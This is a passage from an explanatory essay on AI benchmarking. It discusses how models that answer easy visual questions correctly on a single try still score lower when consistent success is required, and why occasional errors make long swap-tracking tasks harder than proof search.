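Part of the contrast may also reflect the gap between what a model can do at its best and what it does every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, measures this gap on easy tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Its 544 questions come in groups of four closely related versions. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and given four tries they succeeded at least once in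 every group. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that requires consistent success across repeated tries and related versions.

Some gap of this kind is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The choice of questions also affects the scores, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it. Since 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about images, the results provide little evidence about tracking in text.

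A search for a proof can fail many times and needs to succeed only once, as long as a checker can recognize a correct proof, but a model that follows 1,000 swaps in a single attempt has to get every swap right. A model could therefore do well at finding proofs and badly at tracking swaps just because it makes occasional mistakes. Researchers could check this by giving one model the same swap problems many times and seeing whether it ever gets the long ones right.
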